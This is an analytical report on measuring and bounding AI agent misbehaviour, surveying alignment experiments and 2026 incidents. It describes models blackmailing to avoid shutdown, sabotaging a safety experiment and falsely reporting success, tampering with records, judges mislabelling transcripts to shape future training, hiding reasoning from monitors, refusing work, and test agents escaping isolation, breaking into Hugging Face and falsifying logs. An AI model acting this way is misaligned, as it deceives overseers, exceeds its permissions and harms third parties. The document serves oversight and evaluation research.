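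Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Their benchmark, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure the safety of self-driving cars accurately until a great many of them are already on the road.

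Part of this problem doesn't apply to language-model agents. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system received one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test, engineers could show that it met their one-in-a-billion target in 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because real-time software is seldom like that. An aircraft's flight controls, for example, receive ten or more inputs a second. The charity's agent is much closer to the exception, since it handles about six emails an hour and its developer can run thousands of copies.

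Running the tests on such an agent is easier than preparing and grading them. Someone must supply realistic emails and, as Butler and Finelli note, determine whether each answer was right. Checking three million replies at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Developers therefore rely on artificial emails and AI judges, either of which can invalidate the calculation.

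### Close variants, new mail and hostile users

The rule of three applies to fresh cases that testers pick at random from real use. Many test suites instead use a fixed list of questions, and the model answers each one once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much one try per question can hide. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

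The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every family of question variants at least once. When a model had to answer every variant correctly on every try, the five averaged 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

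These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for email. Part of the drop is also arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right ten times in a row only 74% of the time.

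If the charity's agent handles the false accountant's email correctly on 97% of attempts, one test of that email will almost certainly look clean. An insurer who cares about the average leak rate learns more from testing a new email than from repeating an old one. But a regulator who wants to know whether the agent resists this fraud should ask for many repetitions of the test, with varied wording.

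Distribution shift is a larger problem. Suppose the agent leaks only to impostors, and to 1% of them. If one test email in 1,000 comes from an impostor, the overall leak rate is one in 100,000, and the agent will pass 10,000 tests about nine times in ten. If a fraud campaign then raises the impostors' share of the charity's mail to 5%, the same agent will leak once in 2,000 emails. That means 25 leaks a year, more than the upper bound of 15 calculated from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Evaluation awareness could widen the difference between tests and deployment, because an agent that recognizes a test might behave differently in it.

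The calculation also fails for hostile users, because they don't pick emails at random. A fraudster can rent the same commercial model, test emails on it in private and send the charity only the version that worked. If the agent leaks in response to one variant in 10,000, someone who tries 20,000 random variants has an 86% chance of finding at least one that works, and someone who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer.

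Testers can partly repair this by counting attackers instead of emails. If 30 independent teams each spend a week trying to extract the donor list and all of them fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of similar attackers who would succeed. That bound is weak, but it is meaningful evidence about determined fraudsters, which 10,000 ordinary emails could never provide. Lowering the bound to one attacker in 1,000 would take 3,000 teams, all of them failing.

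### Judges with the same blind spot

Suppose the agent discloses donor information in 50 of 10,000 test replies, always by mentioning in a thank-you letter what the neighbours gave. The AI judge, which comes from the same family of models, also does not classify this as a disclosure and marks all 10,000 replies as clean. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.03%, but the true rate is 0.5%, about 17 times higher. More tests make the error worse, since after a million replies the reported bound would fall to 0.0003% while the true rate would still be 0.5%.

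Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. Three judges who each independently miss one leak in ten would all miss a given leak one time in 1,000. If they all miss the same tenth of the leaks, the second and third judges add nothing. Software engineers met this problem long before language models, when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail at different times. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

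The charity could have staff reread a random sample of the replies that the judge approved. If the true leak rate were 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five leaks, with a less than 1% chance of containing none. If careful readers found none, the upper bound on the rate of leaks the judge had missed would be three in 1,000. An auditor should use this bound, which is ten times weaker than the one the judge's verdicts seemed to support.

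*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of methods that certify alignment statistically. Such methods often use proxy data, such as a learned evaluator's verdicts, in place of direct observations of harm. The proxy can make the results depend on one another, so 10,000 verdicts are no longer 10,000 independent pieces of evidence. A system may then look certified and still violate its safety constraints. The paper also derives conditions sufficient to make the certificates valid again, so the weakness doesn't rule out the whole approach.

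### Training that comes with a probability

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that training can offer a probabilistic guarantee, although critics sometimes say it can offer none. Their method uses people's judgements of helpfulness to train a reward model and people's judgements of harm to train a separate cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores.

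The developer splits the prompts into two sets. On the first set, the method trains a candidate model to earn high rewards while a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its cost stays under a limit. On the second set, which played no part in the training, it tests the candidate. If the $m$ test answers have an average cost $\bar z$ and a standard deviation $s$, the upper bound on the true average cost is

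$$U = \bar z + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the failure probability $\delta$ that the developer will tolerate. The method releases the candidate only if $U$ is at most zero. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found". Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of releasing a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$.

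Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 5 and $\delta = 0.1$. With 4,000 test prompts, $U$ is about −0.4 and the model passes. With 100 prompts, $U$ is about +0.14 and the developer gets no model. An institution should value a method that can return no model, which ordinary RLHF cannot do.

The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent samples and that their average cost follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true of large samples. If the costs are bounded, another inequality makes the second assumption unnecessary. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts in use have the same distribution as prompts in training, and they acknowledge that new phrasing or adversarial users could weaken the guarantee.

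The guarantee also covers only the average cost. In the example above, if costs followed a bell curve, 46% of individual answers would still score above zero. And because a learned model assigns the costs, the guarantee doesn't account for harms that model fails to detect. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone, and Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so they don't fix where zero falls. Adding ten to every score would fit the data equally well and could turn a pass into a failure. Someone therefore has to check which scores correspond to answers that people would call harmful.

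Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee by running the method 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with $\delta$ set to 10%. The method never released a model that was unsafe by the cost model's own measure. By the rule of three, 30 clean trials give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. This is just consistent with the promise, and 30 trials could not have established a much lower rate. The trials also resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent.

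An average lets good behaviour in common situations make up for bad behaviour in rare ones. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) avoids this by breaking the developer's intention into many separate requirements. Each has its own range of situations, measure of failure and acceptable level of failure. For the charity, one requirement might be that the agent reveals gifts to relatives in at most 2% of emails designed to tempt it. Doing better than 2% doesn't make up for failing any other requirement.

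They then ask what a developer can conclude from testing a random sample of requirements. To show with confidence $1-\delta$ that the model violates at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all requirements by more than a margin $\gamma$, it is enough that it passes

$$\left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil \text{ requirements, with } \left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil \text{ examples of each.}$$

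For 95% confidence, a share of 1% and a margin of ten percentage points, that comes to 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 tests. The first formula gives twice as many requirements as the rule of three, because 35 examples expose a bad violation only about half the time.

This certificate covers requirements that the developer never trained on. But the developer must finalize the model before the test, and must draw a fresh sample if it adjusts the model in response to the results. The percentages also apply only to the collection of requirements the developer samples from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions is still an unsolved problem, as is avoiding shared blind spots when AI systems write the requirements. If nobody thought to include letters that mention the neighbours, 600 passes provide no evidence of how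 the model handles such letters.

### What a moderate bound is good for

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability that engineers can scientifically justify "relatively modest". Advocates of empirical alignment can accept this and reply that modest claims are often all people need. The safety engineer Peter Bishop responded to Kalra and Paddock's result in a mailing list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), arguing that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. About a million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than other cars, and 100 cars could cover that in a year. Seat belts and airbags would still prevent deaths in most crashes.

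The charity could do the same by counting how often its agent opens the donor file without a reason. If this happens a hundred times as often as leaks, a hundredth as many tests will give an equally precise estimate. Like Bishop's argument, this works only while the ratio between the minor event and the serious one stays the same. A fraudster who persuades the agent to send the file at the first attempt would change that ratio.

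How low the bound must be also depends on what the system replaces. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. The charity's staff presumably send letters to the wrong person sometimes. If they do so once in 1,000 letters, 10,000 clean and properly checked tests are enough to show the agent does better on ordinary mail.

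Some of the narrowing can come from the system's design. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, quotes one who could accept variable wording from a language model as long as the data behind it were correct. The charity could likewise have ordinary software fill in names and amounts and leave only the phrasing to the agent, so that there is less to test. The same study calls statistical trust the "most demanding paradigm to operationalize", because the organisations around the system must accept success criteria that allow for some failures.

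An insurer that does accept them could begin with a small policy and require staff to read every letter before it goes out. Each correct letter would then count as a test on real mail rather than artificial emails, judged by a person rather than an AI. After 50,000 letters without a leak, the bound on the leak rate would be six in 100,000. The bound would still not cover fraudsters who search for weaknesses, and the count would have to start again when the developer replaced the model.

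## Experiments on trained behaviour

Developers replace their models every few months, so an insurer or regulator needs to know whether the next model is likely to behave better than the last. Experiments mostly suggest that it will, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour researchers have set out to fix. They provide less evidence about failures nobody has looked for, and about models that behave well only because they recognise a test.

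### Improvement across the models of 2025

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues for empirical alignment in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Early in 2025, he feared that companies' much heavier use of reinforcement learning would produce models that pursued their own goals and hid them. The first heavily trained models gave him some reason to think so. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to rig the tests that its code had to pass, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of these models would blackmail people in simulations to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about the danger, but says the memo "didn't age well".

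Leike bases his change of mind mainly on automated audits. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as a shutdown that will go ahead unless someone comes to harm, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, behaved much better than the two models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same months, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available, and adds that results from fixed test sets and users' impressions are consistent with them.

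Leike also describes a targeted fix for agentic misalignment, in which an agent pursues its own aims against its users' instructions, as in the blackmail simulations. Anthropic's researchers wrote some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial data for the reward model. He reports that the rate of this misbehaviour "went to essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

Leike does not think this settles the matter. He describes the present work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what today's models do. Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, improving them would resemble raising the score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team spent much of 2025 on tasks whose answers are hard to judge and made little progress. He hopes instead to build a model that does alignment research as well as people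 do, while people can still check its work, and to have that model work out how to align superhuman models. One reader replied that closely related AI researchers would tend to make the same subtle errors, so science would lose the independent cross-checks that normally catch them. The charity's AI judge has this problem on a small scale, since it overlooks the same leaks as the agent.

An insurer can use the audits to compare models, but not to estimate a failure rate. The audits indicate that newer models misbehave less in the scenarios auditors try, but those scenarios bear little resemblance to the emails a charity receives. Anthropic also uses the audits to decide what to fix, so scores could improve faster than behaviour outside the audits.

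### Whether fixes carry over to new tests

Researchers can check for this by keeping some tests back. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did so for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and the disclosure of personal information. AI agents carried out the research. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to retrain a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt used about half an hour of training and received a score on three to five benchmarks, based on the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

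$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that rises from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents could not succeed by improving the score on only one.

Chen and colleagues hid a further benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger. For privacy, the hidden questions were about the GDPR, the European data protection law, so they were close to what the charity's regulator would ask. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask how many different tests guided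 a fix, and which tests the developer held back.

The agents' best methods also outscored ideas from 28 experienced researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had produced a set of about 2,400 examples that brought that version's audit score to 65%. The version Anthropic released, which had undergone full alignment training, scored 72%.

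These fixes may have made the small models worse at following instructions, since their scores for this fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check for lost ability did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Leike had expected trouble. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, but none of the methods they report came from these attempts.

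Schoen and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, tried to prevent a more serious failure, covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. They used deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to recall written rules, on o3, and its rate of covert actions fell from about 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the fall.

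### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, its test results will overstate how well it behaves. Leike's evidence on this comes from Opus 4.5. Anthropic found and removed training data that was making the model suspect tests. The finished model was less suspicious and also better behaved, whereas one would expect worse behaviour if suspicion had been producing the good behaviour. Leike guesses, partly from methods that examine a model's internal computations, that evaluation awareness has some effect but a minor one compared with the progress made. He says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

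The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has examined the same problem from outside. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. For example, an assistant asked to prepare training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself could do the job badly on purpose. They varied the research aim, the type of task, whether the work would change the assistant itself, and whether a user was present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and produced the simulated software's responses.

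The researchers found no sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm. The two newest Claude models often refused to help, and said so openly.

Souly and colleagues then measured how realistic their simulation was. They took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, a programming agent, and ran similar tasks through the simulation. Models then saw one real and one simulated record and had to identify the simulated one. On ordinary tasks the best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, every model they tried was right more often. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test unprompted in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned before acting. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were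 26.5% and 36.3%.

Not all of this suspicion counts against the results. Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion caused by a clumsy simulation and suspicion caused by the task itself. An email from an unknown accountant asking who the largest donors are looks like a test wherever it arrives. If the charity's agent becomes careful when it sees this email in a simulation, it will probably do the same in the real inbox. The results are misleading only if the agent can tell the simulated office from the real one, for example because the software's responses look invented.

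Finding no sabotage in tests does not prove that a model would never sabotage research. Souly and colleagues accept that a model might do so only when highly confident of escaping notice, or might wait for some trigger. UK AISI has said that a key next step is to search harder for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

### What a deliberate search still finds

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) carried out such a search in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Their earlier work had found that models in simulations resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and they note that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the blackmail tests. This time they invented new workplaces in which a failure would do harm, adjusted the scenarios while testing them on several models, and read the transcripts. They then ran each finished scenario 20 times per model, with GPT-5.5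 as the judge.

In one scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's representations of its own inner states, and the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the training program would load a stored file without checking it. It planted a file of zeros so that the experiment changed nothing, then reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully". It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly. Gemini interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered in secret, but each sometimes blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs.

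Twenty runs without covert sabotage give an upper bound of about 14% on the rate of covert sabotage for each of those ten models. Pooling all 200 runs would lower the bound to 1.5%, but this assumes that the ten models share a single rate, and Gemini's results show how much models can differ.

In a second scenario, involving fraud, the founder of a failing company asks an agent on his laptop to tidy the company's files, which record a $35,000 payment to him. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Sonnet 4.6 never did. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 did so in 2, 8, 3 and 1 runs respectively. Chance may explain some of that variation, but the counts are not evidence that each release is safer than the one before.

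These rates cannot predict how often such behaviour occurs in real offices, because Lynch and colleagues chose scenarios that produced failures. A low rate may mean only that they did not find the version of a scenario in which a particular model fails. An insurer therefore could not use the rates to set a premium. But one clear transcript is enough to show a regulator that a model has the tendency.

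OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found that it improperly released data much less often than an earlier model. But in the same month, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra more often carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks than previous OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other systems rely on. Anyone relying on the claim that models are becoming better aligned therefore needs to know which behaviour has improved.

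### AI judges that give the wrong label on purpose

Lynch and colleagues found another problem in the tools that measure alignment. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, either to avoid distressing AI systems or to avoid helping with mass surveillance. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, and the right label was always "non-compliant".

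The researchers then changed one sentence of the prompt. The standard version of that sentence warned that developers would use transcripts marked non-compliant to train such behaviour out of future models. With this version, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. Its error rate fell to 16.7% when the sentence attached that consequence to the "compliant" label instead, and to 27.8% when the sentence was removed. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. The motive often appeared in the written reasoning. One judge noted that the literal answer was non-compliant, considered what the label would teach future models, and wrote "compliant".

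A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because it then declined to give a usable label. Opus 4.8 gave the right label 92.2% of the time. With the original definition and an explicit option to abstain, the Claude judges mostly abstained, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls. Judges from other companies made far fewer errors under the original prompt, with error rates between 1% and 14%. Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about values that Claude models often defend, so they warn against ranking the companies by these results.

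The finding matters for Leike's argument because his main measure depends on a model judging transcripts. Lynch and colleagues saw the same pattern in the auditing agent used in their own experiments when they asked it to end with a report and a label. The charity's insurer need not worry much, because a judge looking for leaked bank details has no obvious moral reason to lie about them. A regulator asking whether a model will accept correction from its developer has more reason to worry, because the judge may favour one answer. It would help to use judges from different companies, withhold the purpose of the labels from them, and have people check a sample.

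### Whether training removes misbehaviour or only its signs

If developers correct only what they can see, training may teach a model to misbehave less visibly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this can happen. A training run at Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but the penalty was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement, at least part of which was a change in what the model wrote down. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

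The AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports similar accidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). Redwood points out that observers might then miss deliberate misbehaviour or mistake it for an honest error. If developers use the affected models to start off the reasoning of later ones, those later models could pick up the habit. Redwood also acknowledges that Anthropic's own risk report relies little on written reasoning.

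The accident proves that training can hide a behaviour without removing it. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how often this happens in ordinary training, where developers try to avoid it.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, is fairly optimistic in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He observes that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, such as how well they follow their written specification. He thinks the best news is that models show no very significant scheming or collusion, since this lets developers use models to monitor other models. He concedes that if models did begin to scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment.

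Several readers objected that Barak had confused detected misalignment with actual misalignment. They argued that a company that finds a failure will be under great pressure to train it away and ship the product, so its models will come to look aligned whether they are or not. Barak replied that evaluations and monitoring miss things but are not useless, so there is a limit to how far observed and actual alignment can differ. He also cited people's everyday experience with the models. One critic answered that such experience could easily fail to reveal misalignment, and that there is no reliable way to tell whether a model is aligned.

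The two sides would have to disagree about how often audits expose a model that hides a bad disposition, because that rate determines how much evidence clean audits provide. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that training has taught a model to hide a bad disposition. If 1% of audits would expose such a model, 300 clean audits reduce the auditor's estimate to about 0.5%. If no audit would expose it, the estimate stays at 10% after any number of clean audits.

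Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks today's models are mostly clumsy at hiding misalignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes current models as "pretty well aligned". The misaligned models researchers have found so far stated their bad motives in their reasoning and misbehaved in made-up scenarios. He expects developers to keep fixing such failures, but he also expects later models to hide their failures better, partly because models are already improving at recognising tests.

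Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such training rewards an agent for acquiring resources and influence, and may produce one that plans consistently towards its own long-term goals. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training, to keep those goals from being changed. Once it did, training that rewarded only outcomes would no longer put any pressure on its goals. In early 2024 he put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25%. He thinks developers have not yet seriously encountered it because they have done little training of this kind.

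If Hubinger is right, past improvement is a poor guide to models that are trained differently. He proposes testing the training method itself. Researchers deliberately build models with a known flaw, called "model organisms", and see whether the method removes the flaw and whether their tests detect it. Because they planted the flaw, they know what the tests should find. An auditor could require a developer to show that its process detects a planted disposition to pass on donor data. That would be better evidence than another thousand clean audits, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

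Even Barak thinks the current level of alignment is too low for the most serious uses. He writes that models are "still far from the standards of reliability and security" that such uses require, and that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes that come with capability. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, while the AI professor Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but says companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Kutasov and colleagues measured a roughly 22-fold improvement. However, Russell has far graver harms in mind than a leaked donor list, and his standard would be unreasonably strict for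 an agent that writes thank-you letters.

### Random and systematic errors

The remaining failures may also differ in kind, which affects how an institution should guard against them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error on a task into two parts and called the random share "error-incoherence":

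$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Suppose each reply from the charity's agent is scored 1 if it leaks and 0 if it does not, and $q$ is the chance that the agent leaks when it answers a particular email. The average squared error is then $q$, the squared bias is $q^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$. Two agents that both leak in 10% of replies can therefore differ in how much of their error is random. If an agent has a 10% chance of leaking whatever the email, 90% of its error is random. If it always leaks in reply to a tenth of emails and never in reply to the rest, none of its error is random.

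A simple remedy is to have the charity's agent draft five independent replies to each email and follow the majority on whether to disclose anything, but this would help only the first agent. Its leak rate would fall from 10% to about 0.9%. The second agent's would stay at 10%, because all five drafts would make the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions. The random part of the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. They caution that averaging is impractical for agents that act in the world, since actions are often irreversible. Draft emails are an exception because they can be discarded before anything is sent.

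In their main experiments, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of its error. This held even among attempts at the same question, where long and short attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more random errors on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

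If that is correct, it helps an insurer more than a regulator who is looking for hidden objectives. Repeated tests can measure random errors, and second attempts can catch many of them. Random errors can still do harm. A fraudster who sends the same email ten times to an agent with a 10% leak rate has a 65% chance of success, and majority voting would cut that chance to about 8%.

To find systematic errors, testers have to vary the situations and search for the ones that cause trouble, because repeating the same test reveals nothing new. Every copy of the model will also make the same mistake, so a fraudster who discovers it can use it against every charity that rents the model. But once testers have found such an error, they can reproduce it at will and confirm that a repair works.

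The experiments are weak evidence about whether a hidden objective exists, because Hägele and colleagues measured tasks with known right answers, where a hidden objective would give a model little reason to fail. They believe the training objectives for these tasks were not seriously flawed, and worry that bias would come to dominate where objectives are seriously flawed. Capable models can also fail systematically, as the judges that mislabelled transcripts did. When Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls, the measure used for the charity's leaks implies that at most about 14% of that error could have been random.

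Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects to the conclusion that organisations should concentrate on preventing accidents. A model can give consistent answers and pass its validation tests while gradually moving away from the facts as developers update it, a failure she calls "epistemic drift". Kinne has an interest in the problem because she founded a venture around a method for detecting it, and she gives no measurements of how common it is in language models. In the formula's terms, drift is a bias that grows over time. A test with up-to-date correct answers would detect it, but many organisations validate a system once and then keep using the same answers. The charity would need to compare a fresh sample of replies with its actual donor records after every update, because an agent that consistently works from last year's refund policy will look reliable to anyone who checks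 only whether its answers agree.

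## Incidents on real computer systems

Most of the misbehaviour described so far happened in simulations, where it could not hurt anyone. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had also misbehaved on other organisations' computer systems. Institutions that had played no part in testing the models, including a state attorney general and a city police force, then had to respond.

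### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI left off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work and relied on isolation instead. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" when it announced the incident on July 21. Agents could install software packages through an internal service, but they should have had no other route to the internet and no way to reach one another.

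OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents used the package service as a message board and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model, never intended for release, drove most of the attack, but agents running the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

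OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files sent between them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first said they were after the solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the motive METR identified. OpenAI's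 version of the scorer didn't check transcripts, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours before it began quickly joined in. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. The charity's false accountant would exploit the same weakness. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

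METR also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These falsifications were small and aimed at the automated scorer, not at people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed larger ones. An auditor who relies on an agent's logs should therefore ask whether the agent can alter them.

The investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information, though METR reports no important redactions beyond those it marks. The agreed scope did not cover whether the safeguards worked or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. An insurer would want to know both, and the main evidence on whether the safeguards worked is OpenAI's own account.

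### Warnings that did not stop the tests

According to that account, the warnings began two months before the break-in. On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking others for a missing file. Late that month an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. They advised that the test could continue.

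The package service crashed on July 4, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the break-in began.

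OpenAI argues that safeguards it already had would have done much better. Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, were not running on these tests. OpenAI says that with its current monitors, the security team would have received an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for the charity, whose agent would run with such protections. The claim about monitors is less reassuring, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident, which makes the retrospective test easier to pass. An alert also may not be enough, since on June 27 one did reach people who could have stopped the run.

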